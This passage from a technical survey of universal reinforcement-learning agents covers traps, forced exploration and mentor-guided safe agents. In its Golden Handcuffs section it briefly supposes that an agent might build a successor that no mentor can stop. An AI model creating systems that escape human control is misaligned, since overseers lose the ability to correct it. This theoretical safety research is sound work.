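Thompson sampling needs a prior, which determines how soon it tries something. It can handle a whole countable class of environments at once, including stochastic ones, whereas the optimistic agent needs a finite class or a schedule for extending it. But the optimistic agent has explicit error bounds and needs no prior weights. Sunehag and Hutter defend optimism as a weaker form of rationality. Under the classical axioms, an agent evaluates bets with a single probability distribution, while their optimistic agent has a set of distributions and accepts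 a bet if any of them makes it look favourable. It might accept either side of the same bet, but it faces its choices one at a time and can often learn how a bet would have ended only by taking it.

The guarantee for Thompson sampling holds for every prior that gives $\mu$ positive weight, so we should not expect too much of it. AIXI's class contains the mixture $\xi$ itself, and a designer can give $\xi$ a prior weight of 0.99, which evidence never changes. The guarantee still applies, even though the agent then acts Bayes-optimally in 99 draws out of 100.

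Both methods avoid the hardest part of Bayes-optimal planning, working out how the agent's beliefs would change after every possible future. Thompson sampling solves one known environment per horizon, while optimism solves every remaining one and compares them. Both still take a lot of computation in large problems. Arumugam and Griffiths note that tracking the beliefs and planning in the sampled environment are both hard outside small, finite tasks. They built a Thompson sampler from three language models, which update a written summary of the beliefs, draw a hypothesis from it and act on that hypothesis. It explored well in several tasks, but when transitions involved chance, its performance worsened as the task grew because the language model planned poorly.

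The drawback is that the agent has no reason to act only to gain information. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that nothing is uncertain in a sampled model, so its optimal policy never includes an action that is useful only for gaining information. The same is true of an optimistic model. Suppose one of 100 levers gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the agent can use one step to read a label that names the right lever. A patient Bayes-optimal agent reads the label. The Thompson sampler and the optimistic agent try lever after lever, about 50 on average, and the Thompson sampler may keep pulling each wrong one for a whole horizon. An advantage of ignoring the value of information is that neither agent would read the book with a million useless pages or investigate an option that can give at most 0.3 when another gives at least 0.7.

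They also pursue small improvements regardless of how much reward they lose in the search. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with a first lever that gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and $n$ others, of which one gives 1 and the rest give 0. With $n=100$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever and loses 0.1 over 100 steps compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling loses about 50 searching for the best lever, even if it drops each wrong one after a single pull, and an optimistic agent does the same.

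Planning with one sampled or optimistic model is dangerous near a possible trap. In the earlier example, an untried action either gives a reward of 1 forever or leaves the agent with 0 forever. The optimistic agent takes this action on the first step. A Thompson sampler that gives the good environment a weight of 0.3 has a 97% probability of taking it within ten draws. A weight of 0.001 would delay the action for about a thousand draws, but not prevent it. A proof that avoids this problem has to assume that there are no such traps. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024), for instance, shows that the sampling error goes to zero with probability 1, under conditions that exclude states the agent can never leave.

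Sunehag and Hutter suggest having a pessimist first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment in the class. The optimist would then choose among the remaining actions. The error bounds would apply only to those actions, which may not include the best one. In the earlier heaven and hell example, the pessimist rules out both moves.

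## Traps and exploration guided by a mentor

An optimistic agent that enters a trap on its first step is asymptotically optimal from its second step on, because the value gap measures only what it could still gain. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that picks hell in the heaven and hell example counts as a success by this standard.

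Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about the true environment, every asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. Bad luck is therefore not the only reason such agents enter traps.

### What "destroyed" and "incapacitated" mean

The theorem applies to any event $E$ that could occur in the agent's history. The most interesting case is the agent's destruction, which Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it perceives, or that a person who reads the history judges the agent to have been destroyed.

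An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognizable chances to cause it. Some situation that a program can recognize from the history must occur infinitely often. There must also be a computable plan that, when followed for $k$ steps from that situation, always has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of causing the event, for some fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon>0$. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The agent is incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible.

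Suppose a robot lives in a house 200 steps from a cliff. Even if it never goes near the edge, its destruction remains accessible as long as it keeps coming home, because from there it could drive over the cliff in little more than 200 steps. Its destruction becomes inaccessible if, for example, someone fences off the cliff or removes the robot's wheels, and no other danger remains.

Cohen and colleagues chose the word "incapacitated" because a person or an autopilot that can't destroy itself must have lost many ordinary abilities. They note that even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction. They concede that an event could become inaccessible for odd reasons, without real incapacity. For example, a robot could keep moving further from the cliff, so that no fixed number of steps would always be enough to get back.

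The assumption about the true environment is called No Heaven:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The agent may receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but its value must eventually stay below some bound less than 1. If the agent could secure a reward of 1 at every step, it would have nothing better to find and could safely stop exploring.

Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly optimal agent, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that no suitable situation makes up a lasting share of all steps.

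### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof depends on a lemma. For any computable plan, any recognizable situation that keeps occurring, and any number of steps $m$, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

1. Suppose the agent has completed the plan $n-1$ times. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until the agent completes the plan once more, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. $\nu$ is computable, so the agent has to do well there too.
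2. Suppose the agent came within one step of completing the plan infinitely often but never took that step. Its experience would be the same in $\nu$ as in $\mu$. In $\nu$, taking the step is worth 1, while by No Heaven the agent's own value stays below 1 by a fixed amount. The value gap in $\nu$ would therefore not go to zero. So the agent can come within one step of completing the plan only finitely often without completing it.
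3. Suppose the agent never completed the plan again. If the plan has one step, the agent is one step from completing it every time the situation occurs, which is infinitely often. This contradicts step 2. If the plan has two steps, the one-step case shows that the agent takes the first step infinitely often, and each time it is one step from completing the plan. The same reasoning extends to plans of any length.

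The agent therefore keeps completing each plan as long as it has opportunities to. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ on each attempt, the chance of surviving $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this chance is below 1% after 500 attempts, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue. It can stay above zero only if the opportunities stop.

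The paper recounts how a co-author wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly, and worried about what might be lost by never finding out. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually test such possibilities.

Researchers already knew that algorithms designed for low regret fall into traps. This theorem is more surprising because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even without the No Heaven assumption.

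The theorem gives no time limit. If the 21-step code in the earlier lock example destroyed the agent instead of opening the lock, the burst policy would still take about $10^{889}$ steps to enter the code. A trap only a step or two away is a more immediate danger.

### What the ergodicity assumption hides

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Cohen and colleagues call an environment ergodic if, from any state, some policy reaches any other state with probability 1. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter textbook definition, which requires that the agent can get from any state to any other under every fixed deterministic policy. With either definition, the agent can recover from any mistake. The recoverability condition in the previous section's regret theorem plays a similar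 role in general environments.

Baumann and colleagues use the example of a delivery robot to show what the assumption hides. The robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The robot averages about 89 points per trip on the direct route and 80 on the safe one.

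If the owner replaced the robot for free after every accident, the direct route would earn 89 points per trip. Without a replacement, the robot can expect to make only 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. The safe route earns more than that in 112 trips, and the robot can keep using it indefinitely. For the same number of planned trips, the direct route has the higher expected total up to 22 trips, and the safe route does from 23 trips on.

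Cohen and colleagues compare ergodicity with another common simplifying assumption, that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm designed for normal noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise is different, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a non-ergodic one, because the ergodicity assumption rules out catastrophes.

No algorithm can guarantee high reward without some assumption, as the heaven and hell example shows. Plaut and colleagues sort such assumptions into three kinds: every error is recoverable, the agent knows enough in advance to avoid disaster, or someone helps it.

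### Bayes-optimality or outside guidance

The theorem strengthens the case for settling for Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. But the dogmatic prior shows that Bayes-optimality alone does not determine how much risk an agent should take.

A guide can help a Bayes-optimal agent by keeping it in situations where learning is less risky. Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising children. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. When the protection ends, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

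An agent with a good model could also explore safely without a mentor, by exploring only where it is sure that nothing can go permanently wrong. Similarly, someone who tries a new dish may not know whether it will taste good, but can be confident that it isn't poisonous. This strategy would not make the agent asymptotically optimal, because the theory also includes environments where the rules later change. The agent would also need a reliable way to tell which unknowns are harmless. It can't learn this by testing the harmful ones, but a mentor can supply some of that knowledge.

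### Letting the mentor explore

Mentee, an agent proposed by Cohen and colleagues, usually takes the Bayes-optimal action but sometimes lets a mentor choose. The mentor may be a person or a program and doesn't have to be an expert. Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. The probability that it hands over control depends on how much it expects to learn about both by watching the mentor for various numbers of steps. This rule is close to Inq's, except that Mentee learns from the mentor's actions instead of planning its own experiments.

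If the horizon is bounded, the probability of handing over control goes to zero, and the mentor's policy $\pi^h$ does not stay better than Mentee's policy $\pi^M$:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi^M}_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^h}_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\ge0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

By the same argument as for Inq, Mentee eventually predicts the results of the mentor's policy correctly. If that policy were clearly better than its own, Mentee would switch to it.

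Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and the three other learning agents, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

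This supports using a mentor rather than exploring by trial and error. But it doesn't show whether a mentor's guidance is better than the caution of a plain Bayes-optimal agent, because the experiment didn't include one. All the learning agents initially believed that each cell had a one in four chance of being a trap. A Bayes-optimal agent with that belief would have had little reason to enter an unknown cell, and would probably have avoided both the traps and the dispensers.

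Mentee's guarantee is also limited to exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might still destroy itself when it follows its own plan, if its model of the world is wrong.

### Pessimism about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this danger with a pessimistic agent. The agent selects environments in decreasing order of current weight until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. The optimistic agent instead plans for the best remaining environment.

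Suppose an agent believes that an untried action gives reward 1 forever with probability 0.99 and leads to a trap with probability 0.01. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent considers only the good environment and takes the action. With $\beta=0.995$, it also considers the trap, so it keeps to a safe action worth 0.6.

A pessimistic agent would explore very little by itself, so it too has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one model of the mentor and one environment at random from its beliefs, and computes the value of following that model in that environment. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if every available policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor for help goes to zero.

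Their safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Let $E$ be any event that a program can detect within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ before it has happened at least once is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The proof uses a twin of the true environment $\mu$ that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The constant $c_E$ is the twin's prior weight divided by that of $\mu$. Similar twins in the dogmatic prior keep an agent on a bad policy, but here they keep it from doing something new. Until $E$ happens, the twin and $\mu$ fit the evidence equally well. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the environments the agent considers, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or lets the mentor act.

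The theorem covers every event within the limits, so nobody has to define the disaster in advance. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, $\beta$ must be above 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which could raise the weight of the true environment.

A pessimistic agent can improve on its mentor's choices. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives ½. However close $\beta$ is to 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. The mentor has often chosen heads, so caution doesn't prevent the agent from choosing it even more often.

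### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses ordinary expected values to make an agent similarly cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments with rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from changing its behavior and possibly a lot to lose.

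Suppose $L=1{,}000$ and the agent currently gets a reward of 0.6 per step. A new plan would give a reward of 1 per step forever with probability 0.999, and the worst possible reward per step forever with probability 0.001. If the worst reward is 0, the plan is worth 0.999 per step and the agent adopts it. If the worst reward is −1,000, the plan is worth $0.999-1=-0.001$ per step and the agent rejects it.

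The agent has one or more trusted mentors. Unless a mentor is already in control, each step works as follows:

1. If the best value the agent can expect, $V^*_\xi(h_{<t})$, is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
2. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks a mentor at random and lets it act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action.

With $L=1{,}000$, a 0.2% probability of receiving −1,000 forever is enough to trigger the first rule, even if every other possibility promises a reward of 1. Since true rewards are never negative, the environments that predict such losses soon tend to lose weight when the losses don't come. The expected number of steps at which this trigger applies is at most

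$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1{w(\mu)},$$

however long the agent runs. Discounting helps here. The agent's confidence that rewards will *never* be negative may grow more slowly than any computable function, but its confidence about the near future grows much faster.

The random turns also become rarer, but slowly. For a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule gives these figures:

| Step $t$ | Chance of starting a turn | Length of a turn | Approximate share of steps in random turns |
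|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 0.1 | 115 | 93% |
| $10^6$ | 0.01 | 230 | 70% |
| $10^9$ | 0.001 | 345 | 26% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.0001 | 461 | 4% |

**Performance.** Let $D_t$ be the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's from the current history, or 0 if no mentor would do better. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t^2\Big]\le c\,T^{2/3}\ln T,$$

where $c$ depends on $L$, the discount factor, the prior weight of $\mu$ and how often the agent picks each mentor. It follows that the expected number of steps up to $T$ at which $D_t\ge\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. In other words, the agent does about as well as the best mentor, or better, at all but a vanishing share of steps. The random turns make this possible because they let the agent learn what each mentor's policy leads to.

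Ebtekar and Cohen call this regret of order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, but $D_t$ compares the agent with the mentors from the agent's current history, so it drops to zero in a trap. The theorem shares this flaw with asymptotic optimality and needs a separate safety result.

**Safety.** Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether an event $E$ has just occurred. There is a constant $C$ such that if

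$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent's own Bayes-optimal policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has caused it.

For every event with a short description, the prior includes fairly simple environments that behave normally until the event first occurs and then give $-L$ forever. Nothing in the history counts against these environments until the event happens. If the description is short enough, they have enough combined weight to lower the value of any action that causes the event to −1 or less. The Bayes-optimal policy acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action.

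The protection can last beyond the first occurrence. If $L$ is a hundred times larger than the condition requires, the theorem rules out the agent causing any of the first nine occurrences. The agent may cause the tenth or later ones, by which time the event is no longer so unusual.

### What the guarantees cost

A larger $L$ makes the agent safer but weakens its performance bound. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the $L$ needed to rule it out, and if $K(E)+C=100$, $L$ has to be about $10^{30}$. Yet even with $L=1{,}000$, one mentor, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment of 100 bits, the bound is vacuous until about $2\times10^{25}$ steps. Each doubling of $L$ multiplies that number of steps by about 64. The agent may do much better than the bound, but only experiments could show by how much, and Ebtekar and Cohen haven't run any.

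They acknowledge several other limits:

- The agent is incomputable. A version that guards only against quickly detectable events would be computable but still very slow.
- It treats good and bad novelty alike. If an achievement is beyond every mentor and has a short description, the agent may never reach it.
- The mentors must never cause the disaster themselves, even when they take over in a situation that the agent's earlier actions created.
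- The agent might build a successor without the same restraint. A mentor could then take control of the original agent but might be powerless to stop the successor.

The successor problem arises partly because the agent plans as if no mentor would ever take over. It therefore has no direct reason to resist the mentor, but also no reason to make sure a mentor can control whatever it builds.

The Golden Handcuffs agent is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's pessimist, and its guarantees are stronger in some respects. It can learn from several mentors, and its performance theorem gives a rate, while the pessimist's theorem covers only the limit. Its safety condition doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment and holds with certainty, not just with high probability. Both agents rely on environments that punish unprecedented events. The pessimist has to keep those environments in the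 set it plans for, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent makes the punishment so large that even a small weight on them matters.

Plaut and colleagues avoid the flaw in the performance theorem by comparing the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same state, so falling into a trap counts as a loss. They prove that the agent's average regret per step, meaning its shortfall relative to the mentor, goes to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help. This holds even with infinitely many states and irreversible errors. They have to assume that similarity between states can be measured and that what the agent learns in one state is a good guide to similar ones. The agent can then ask for help when a state is unlike any it has seen. If describing a state takes $n$ numbers, total regret grows roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. For $n = 10$,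 halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation inspired by Cohen's work on cautious versions of AIXI, hopes to adapt such safeguards to agents built on language models. One commenter on its announcement doubts that capable AI systems will resemble AIXI. The commenter argues that in practice trainers use reward as a signal to produce the behaviour they want, whereas AIXI is defined as having reward itself as its goal.

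### A bandit with a trap

An agent can also plan for the worst case without a mentor. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, lets an agent consider several possibilities without assigning probabilities to them. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a bandit with two levers. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, each pull of the better lever also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The reported losses fit a 1% chance and runs of 100 pulls.

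The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. One always took the action with the highest expected reward, and another used Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which lever was better, but none for whether the world was risky.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
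| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 |

When risky worlds were common and the prior was right, the greedy Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents performed identically. In a typical run, they pulled the dangerous lever once, and each pull loses 9.6 on average. With the wrong prior, the greedy agent typically pulled it more than 60 times, and its catastrophe rate rose from 4% to 65%. Thompson sampling hardly helped, because it samples from the same mistaken beliefs.

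The comparison depends heavily on how wrong the prior is. In a risky world, the dangerous lever yields an average reward of −9.3 per pull, so a greedy agent that knows which lever is which should avoid the dangerous one whenever it assigns the risky world a probability above 4%. A prior of ½ on the risky world would therefore have made the Bayesian agent about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that in another of their bandits, a uniform prior leads to the same choice as worst-case planning.

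In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. It typically pulled the worse lever on 99 of 100 steps to avoid a danger that was almost never present, losing 0.4 each time.

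## Learning the value of one's own actions in place of planning

AIXI learns only how its environment responds to actions, and it chooses its actions by planning. At each step it uses its current mixture $\xi$ to search the tree of possible futures, performs one action and discards the results of the search.

Planning from scratch at every step wastes a lot of work. With two actions and two percepts, a quarter of the paths the agent searched are still possible after it acts and receives a percept. Extending those by one step, to keep looking equally far ahead, produces as many paths as before. The agent also doesn't get faster with practice. Even if it has worked out the same chess endgame a thousand times, it starts from scratch the next time.

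Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, contrast this with the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs also search, but they learn to predict the moves that the search will pick, so the next search starts from a better guess. The method works well in practice, but there was little theory about when it leads to optimal behaviour. Catt and colleagues therefore defined a universal agent, Self-AIXI, that relies on self-prediction instead of searching for the best plan.

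### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies. The second mixture is the agent's belief about what it will do itself. It starts from a countable class $\mathcal P$ of policies with prior weights $\omega(\pi)$:

$$\zeta(a\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\pi(a\mid h_{<t})\,\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t}).$$

Each time the agent acts, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the policies that gave that action a high probability. It thus updates its beliefs about itself from its own actions, in addition to updating its beliefs about its environment from percepts.

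Let $Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t},a)$ be the value in environment $\nu$ of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ from then on. Averaging over both mixtures gives

$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t},a),$$

and Self-AIXI takes the action for which this is highest:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_aQ^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a).$$

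The agent maximises only over its current action. For later steps, it averages over the actions it expects itself to take, whereas AIXI maximises at every step. By the agent's own estimate, its choice is at least as good as the behaviour $\zeta$ predicts. The agent then updates $\zeta$ on that choice, so $\zeta$ gradually learns to predict these small improvements.

In a simple example, Self-AIXI plays a game in rounds of two moves and knows the rules. "Up" followed by "up" gives a reward of 1 at the end of the round, "up" followed by "down" gives 0, and any round that begins with "down" gives 0.2. If $\zeta$ initially predicts each move with probability ½, beginning with "up" has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent plays "up". It then plays "up" again because that gives 1 instead of 0. After a few rounds, $\zeta$ may give the second "up" a probability of 0.95, which raises the estimate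 for beginning with "up" to 0.95. Self-AIXI now has stored in $\zeta$ what AIXI would work out again in each round.

### The convergence claim and the gap in its proof

Catt and colleagues state that for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb E^{\pi_S}_\mu\big[V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\big]\to0.$$

Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI would from the same history, judged by the beliefs that $\xi$ represents. If $\xi$ also learns to predict the consequences of AIXI's policy correctly, the two agents' actual values in $\mu$ converge as well. The target is AIXI, including its faults, so under a dogmatic prior Self-AIXI would converge to dogmatic behaviour. Catt and colleagues chose this target because they consider asymptotic optimality too strong a requirement, pointing out that agents that meet it destroy themselves.

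The proof goes as follows:

1. If $\mathcal P$ contains $\pi_S$, the mixture $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's actions.
2. The best single action is then hardly better than what $\zeta$ already predicts, so no one-step change improves the agent's behaviour by much.
3. A policy that no one-step change can improve is close to optimal.

Step 3 isn't true in general, so Catt and colleagues add an assumption under which it holds. They call a policy "sensible off-policy" if its expected value gap after the worst action is at most $1+\alpha$ times its gap after the action it takes, where $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap after any other action can be at most about 11% larger. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic classes.

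Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". A short calculation supports this objection. When no one-step change helps, the gap now is at most $\gamma$ times the gap after some other first action. By assumption, the gap after that other action is less than $1/\gamma$ times the gap on the agent's own path. Together, these bounds would make a lasting gap smaller than itself, so it must be zero.

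Wyeth also gives a counterexample, "Sink or swim", which a commentator called Diffractor suggested. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Jumping in gives 0 for one step, after which swimming gives 1 per step forever and sinking gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9, so AIXI jumps.

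Suppose $\zeta$ assigns a probability of only ½ to swimming after a jump. Self-AIXI then values the jump at 0.45 and stays on the island. It knows the environment perfectly, and if it were in the water it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0. But it learns nothing about what it would do in the water by watching itself stay on the island, so the policies in $\mathcal P$ that stay but differ about swimming keep their relative weights forever.

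The "sensible off-policy" condition fails here. On the island the gap is $0.9-0.5=0.4$, and in the water it would be $1-0.5=0.5$, which is 25% larger. This environment is ordinary, so the conjecture looks doubtful.

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one, requiring the agent to be nearly certain both of its environment and that it will go on choosing actions by the same rule. Wyeth has since marked that theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. In the islands example, an agent may be 99% sure that it is $\pi_S$, which never jumps. To predict what would follow a jump, the agent has to set that hypothesis aside and rely on the remaining 1%. If that 1% consists of policies that sink, the agent doesn't jump, and its belief that it never jumps remains correct.

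An agent that doubts its own future actions does have an advantage when its hardware can malfunction. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its later actions as if it were sure to carry them out, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its actions from experience can learn that its plans fail there.

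### AIQI

Self-AIXI still has a model of its environment. Most practical reinforcement learning agents have no such model and directly estimate how much reward each action leads to. Whether such a "model-free" agent could be optimal in general environments was an open problem until *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, August 2026) introduced AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction.

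AIQI predicts its own return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps:

$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^kr_{t+k}.$$

It rounds the return down to a multiple of $1/M$ and calls the result $z_t$. With $M=10$, for example, a return of 0.637 becomes 0.6. The agent's hypotheses are return-predictors, which give a probability for each possible $z_t$ after any history and action. A Bayesian mixture $\psi$ combines them, just as $\xi$ combines environments. The agent's estimate for an action is the average return that $\psi$ predicts:

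$$\hat Q(h_{<t},a)=\sum_zz\,\psi(z\mid h_{<t}a).$$

AIQI takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability $1-\tau$, and picks an action uniformly at random with probability $\tau$. It never simulates future percepts, much like a chess player who chooses a move because it has usually turned out well, without working out the opponent's replies.

The agent knows the return $z_t$ only after $H$ more rewards, so it can't write the latest return into its history and predict the next one. Kim and Lee therefore record a return only at every $N$th step, with $N$ at least $H$, and keep $N$ separate predictors, which they use in turn.

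Let $H=3$ and $N=4$. At step 13, the agent uses the predictor whose record contains the returns from steps 1, 5 and 9. The return from step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, so it is already complete. At step 14, the agent uses another predictor, whose record contains the returns from steps 2, 6 and 10. At step 17, the agent uses the first predictor again, and by then the return from step 13 is available.

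### From one good step to a good policy

For any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, AIQI's parameters can be set so that in every environment $\nu$ of the class

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

This is strong asymptotic optimality with a permanent allowance of $\varepsilon$. No deterministic policy achieves it for small $\varepsilon$ in the class of all computable environments, but AIQI acts at random some of the time. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the conditions come to:

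| Parameter | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | $\tau\le\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 0.001 |
| Rounding levels $M$ | $M\ge10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 |
| Return horizon $H$ | smallest $H$ with $\gamma^H\le\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66 |
| Recording period $N$ | $N\ge H+\log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 104 |

The proof compares two gaps. The one-step gap $\delta_1$ is what the agent could gain by choosing its next action better and then carrying on as usual. The full gap $\delta_\infty$ is the ordinary value gap. Once $\hat Q$ is accurate, $\delta_1$ is small, because AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Kim and Lee then show that

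$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t})\;\le\;\delta_1(h_{<t})+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\delta_\infty(h_{<t}a'e')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action after which the agent's usual behaviour falls furthest short of optimal behaviour, and $e'$ is the percept that follows. So the full gap is at most a one-step gap now plus a discounted full gap one step later. The same inequality applies to that later gap, and so on. With the numbers in the table, Kim and Lee can repeat this $N-H+1=39$ times:

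$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t})\;\le\;\gamma^{39}+\sum_{l=0}^{38}\gamma^l\,\mathbb E[\delta_1\text{ after }l\text{ steps}].$$

The first term is about 0.016. The weights in the sum add up to less than 10, so the one-step gaps must average less than about 0.008. Rounding, cutting off returns after 66 steps and exploring at random each account for at most 0.002 of this 0.008. That leaves the rest for prediction errors, which shrink as the agent learns.

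The futures in this sum follow the actions $a'$ and not the agent's own, so accurate predictions about its usual behaviour wouldn't be enough, as the islands show. Random exploration solves this problem for AIQI, as the "sensible off-policy" condition did for Self-AIXI. With two actions, AIQI takes each of them with probability at least $\tau/2$ at every step, so every sequence of actions has some chance of occurring. A lasting error about such a sequence would also be an error about the agent's own behaviour, and those errors vanish. The proof for Thompson sampling relies on a similar argument.

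This also explains why $N$ has to be larger than $H$. The proof involves predictions that AIQI would make up to 38 steps from now, and the returns those predictions are based on must already be complete at the current step.

Kim and Lee apply the same argument to Self-AIXI. If the agent also acts at random with probability $\tau$, it comes within some $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and the proof no longer needs the disputed condition. On the island, the agent would eventually jump by chance and then almost certainly see itself swim.

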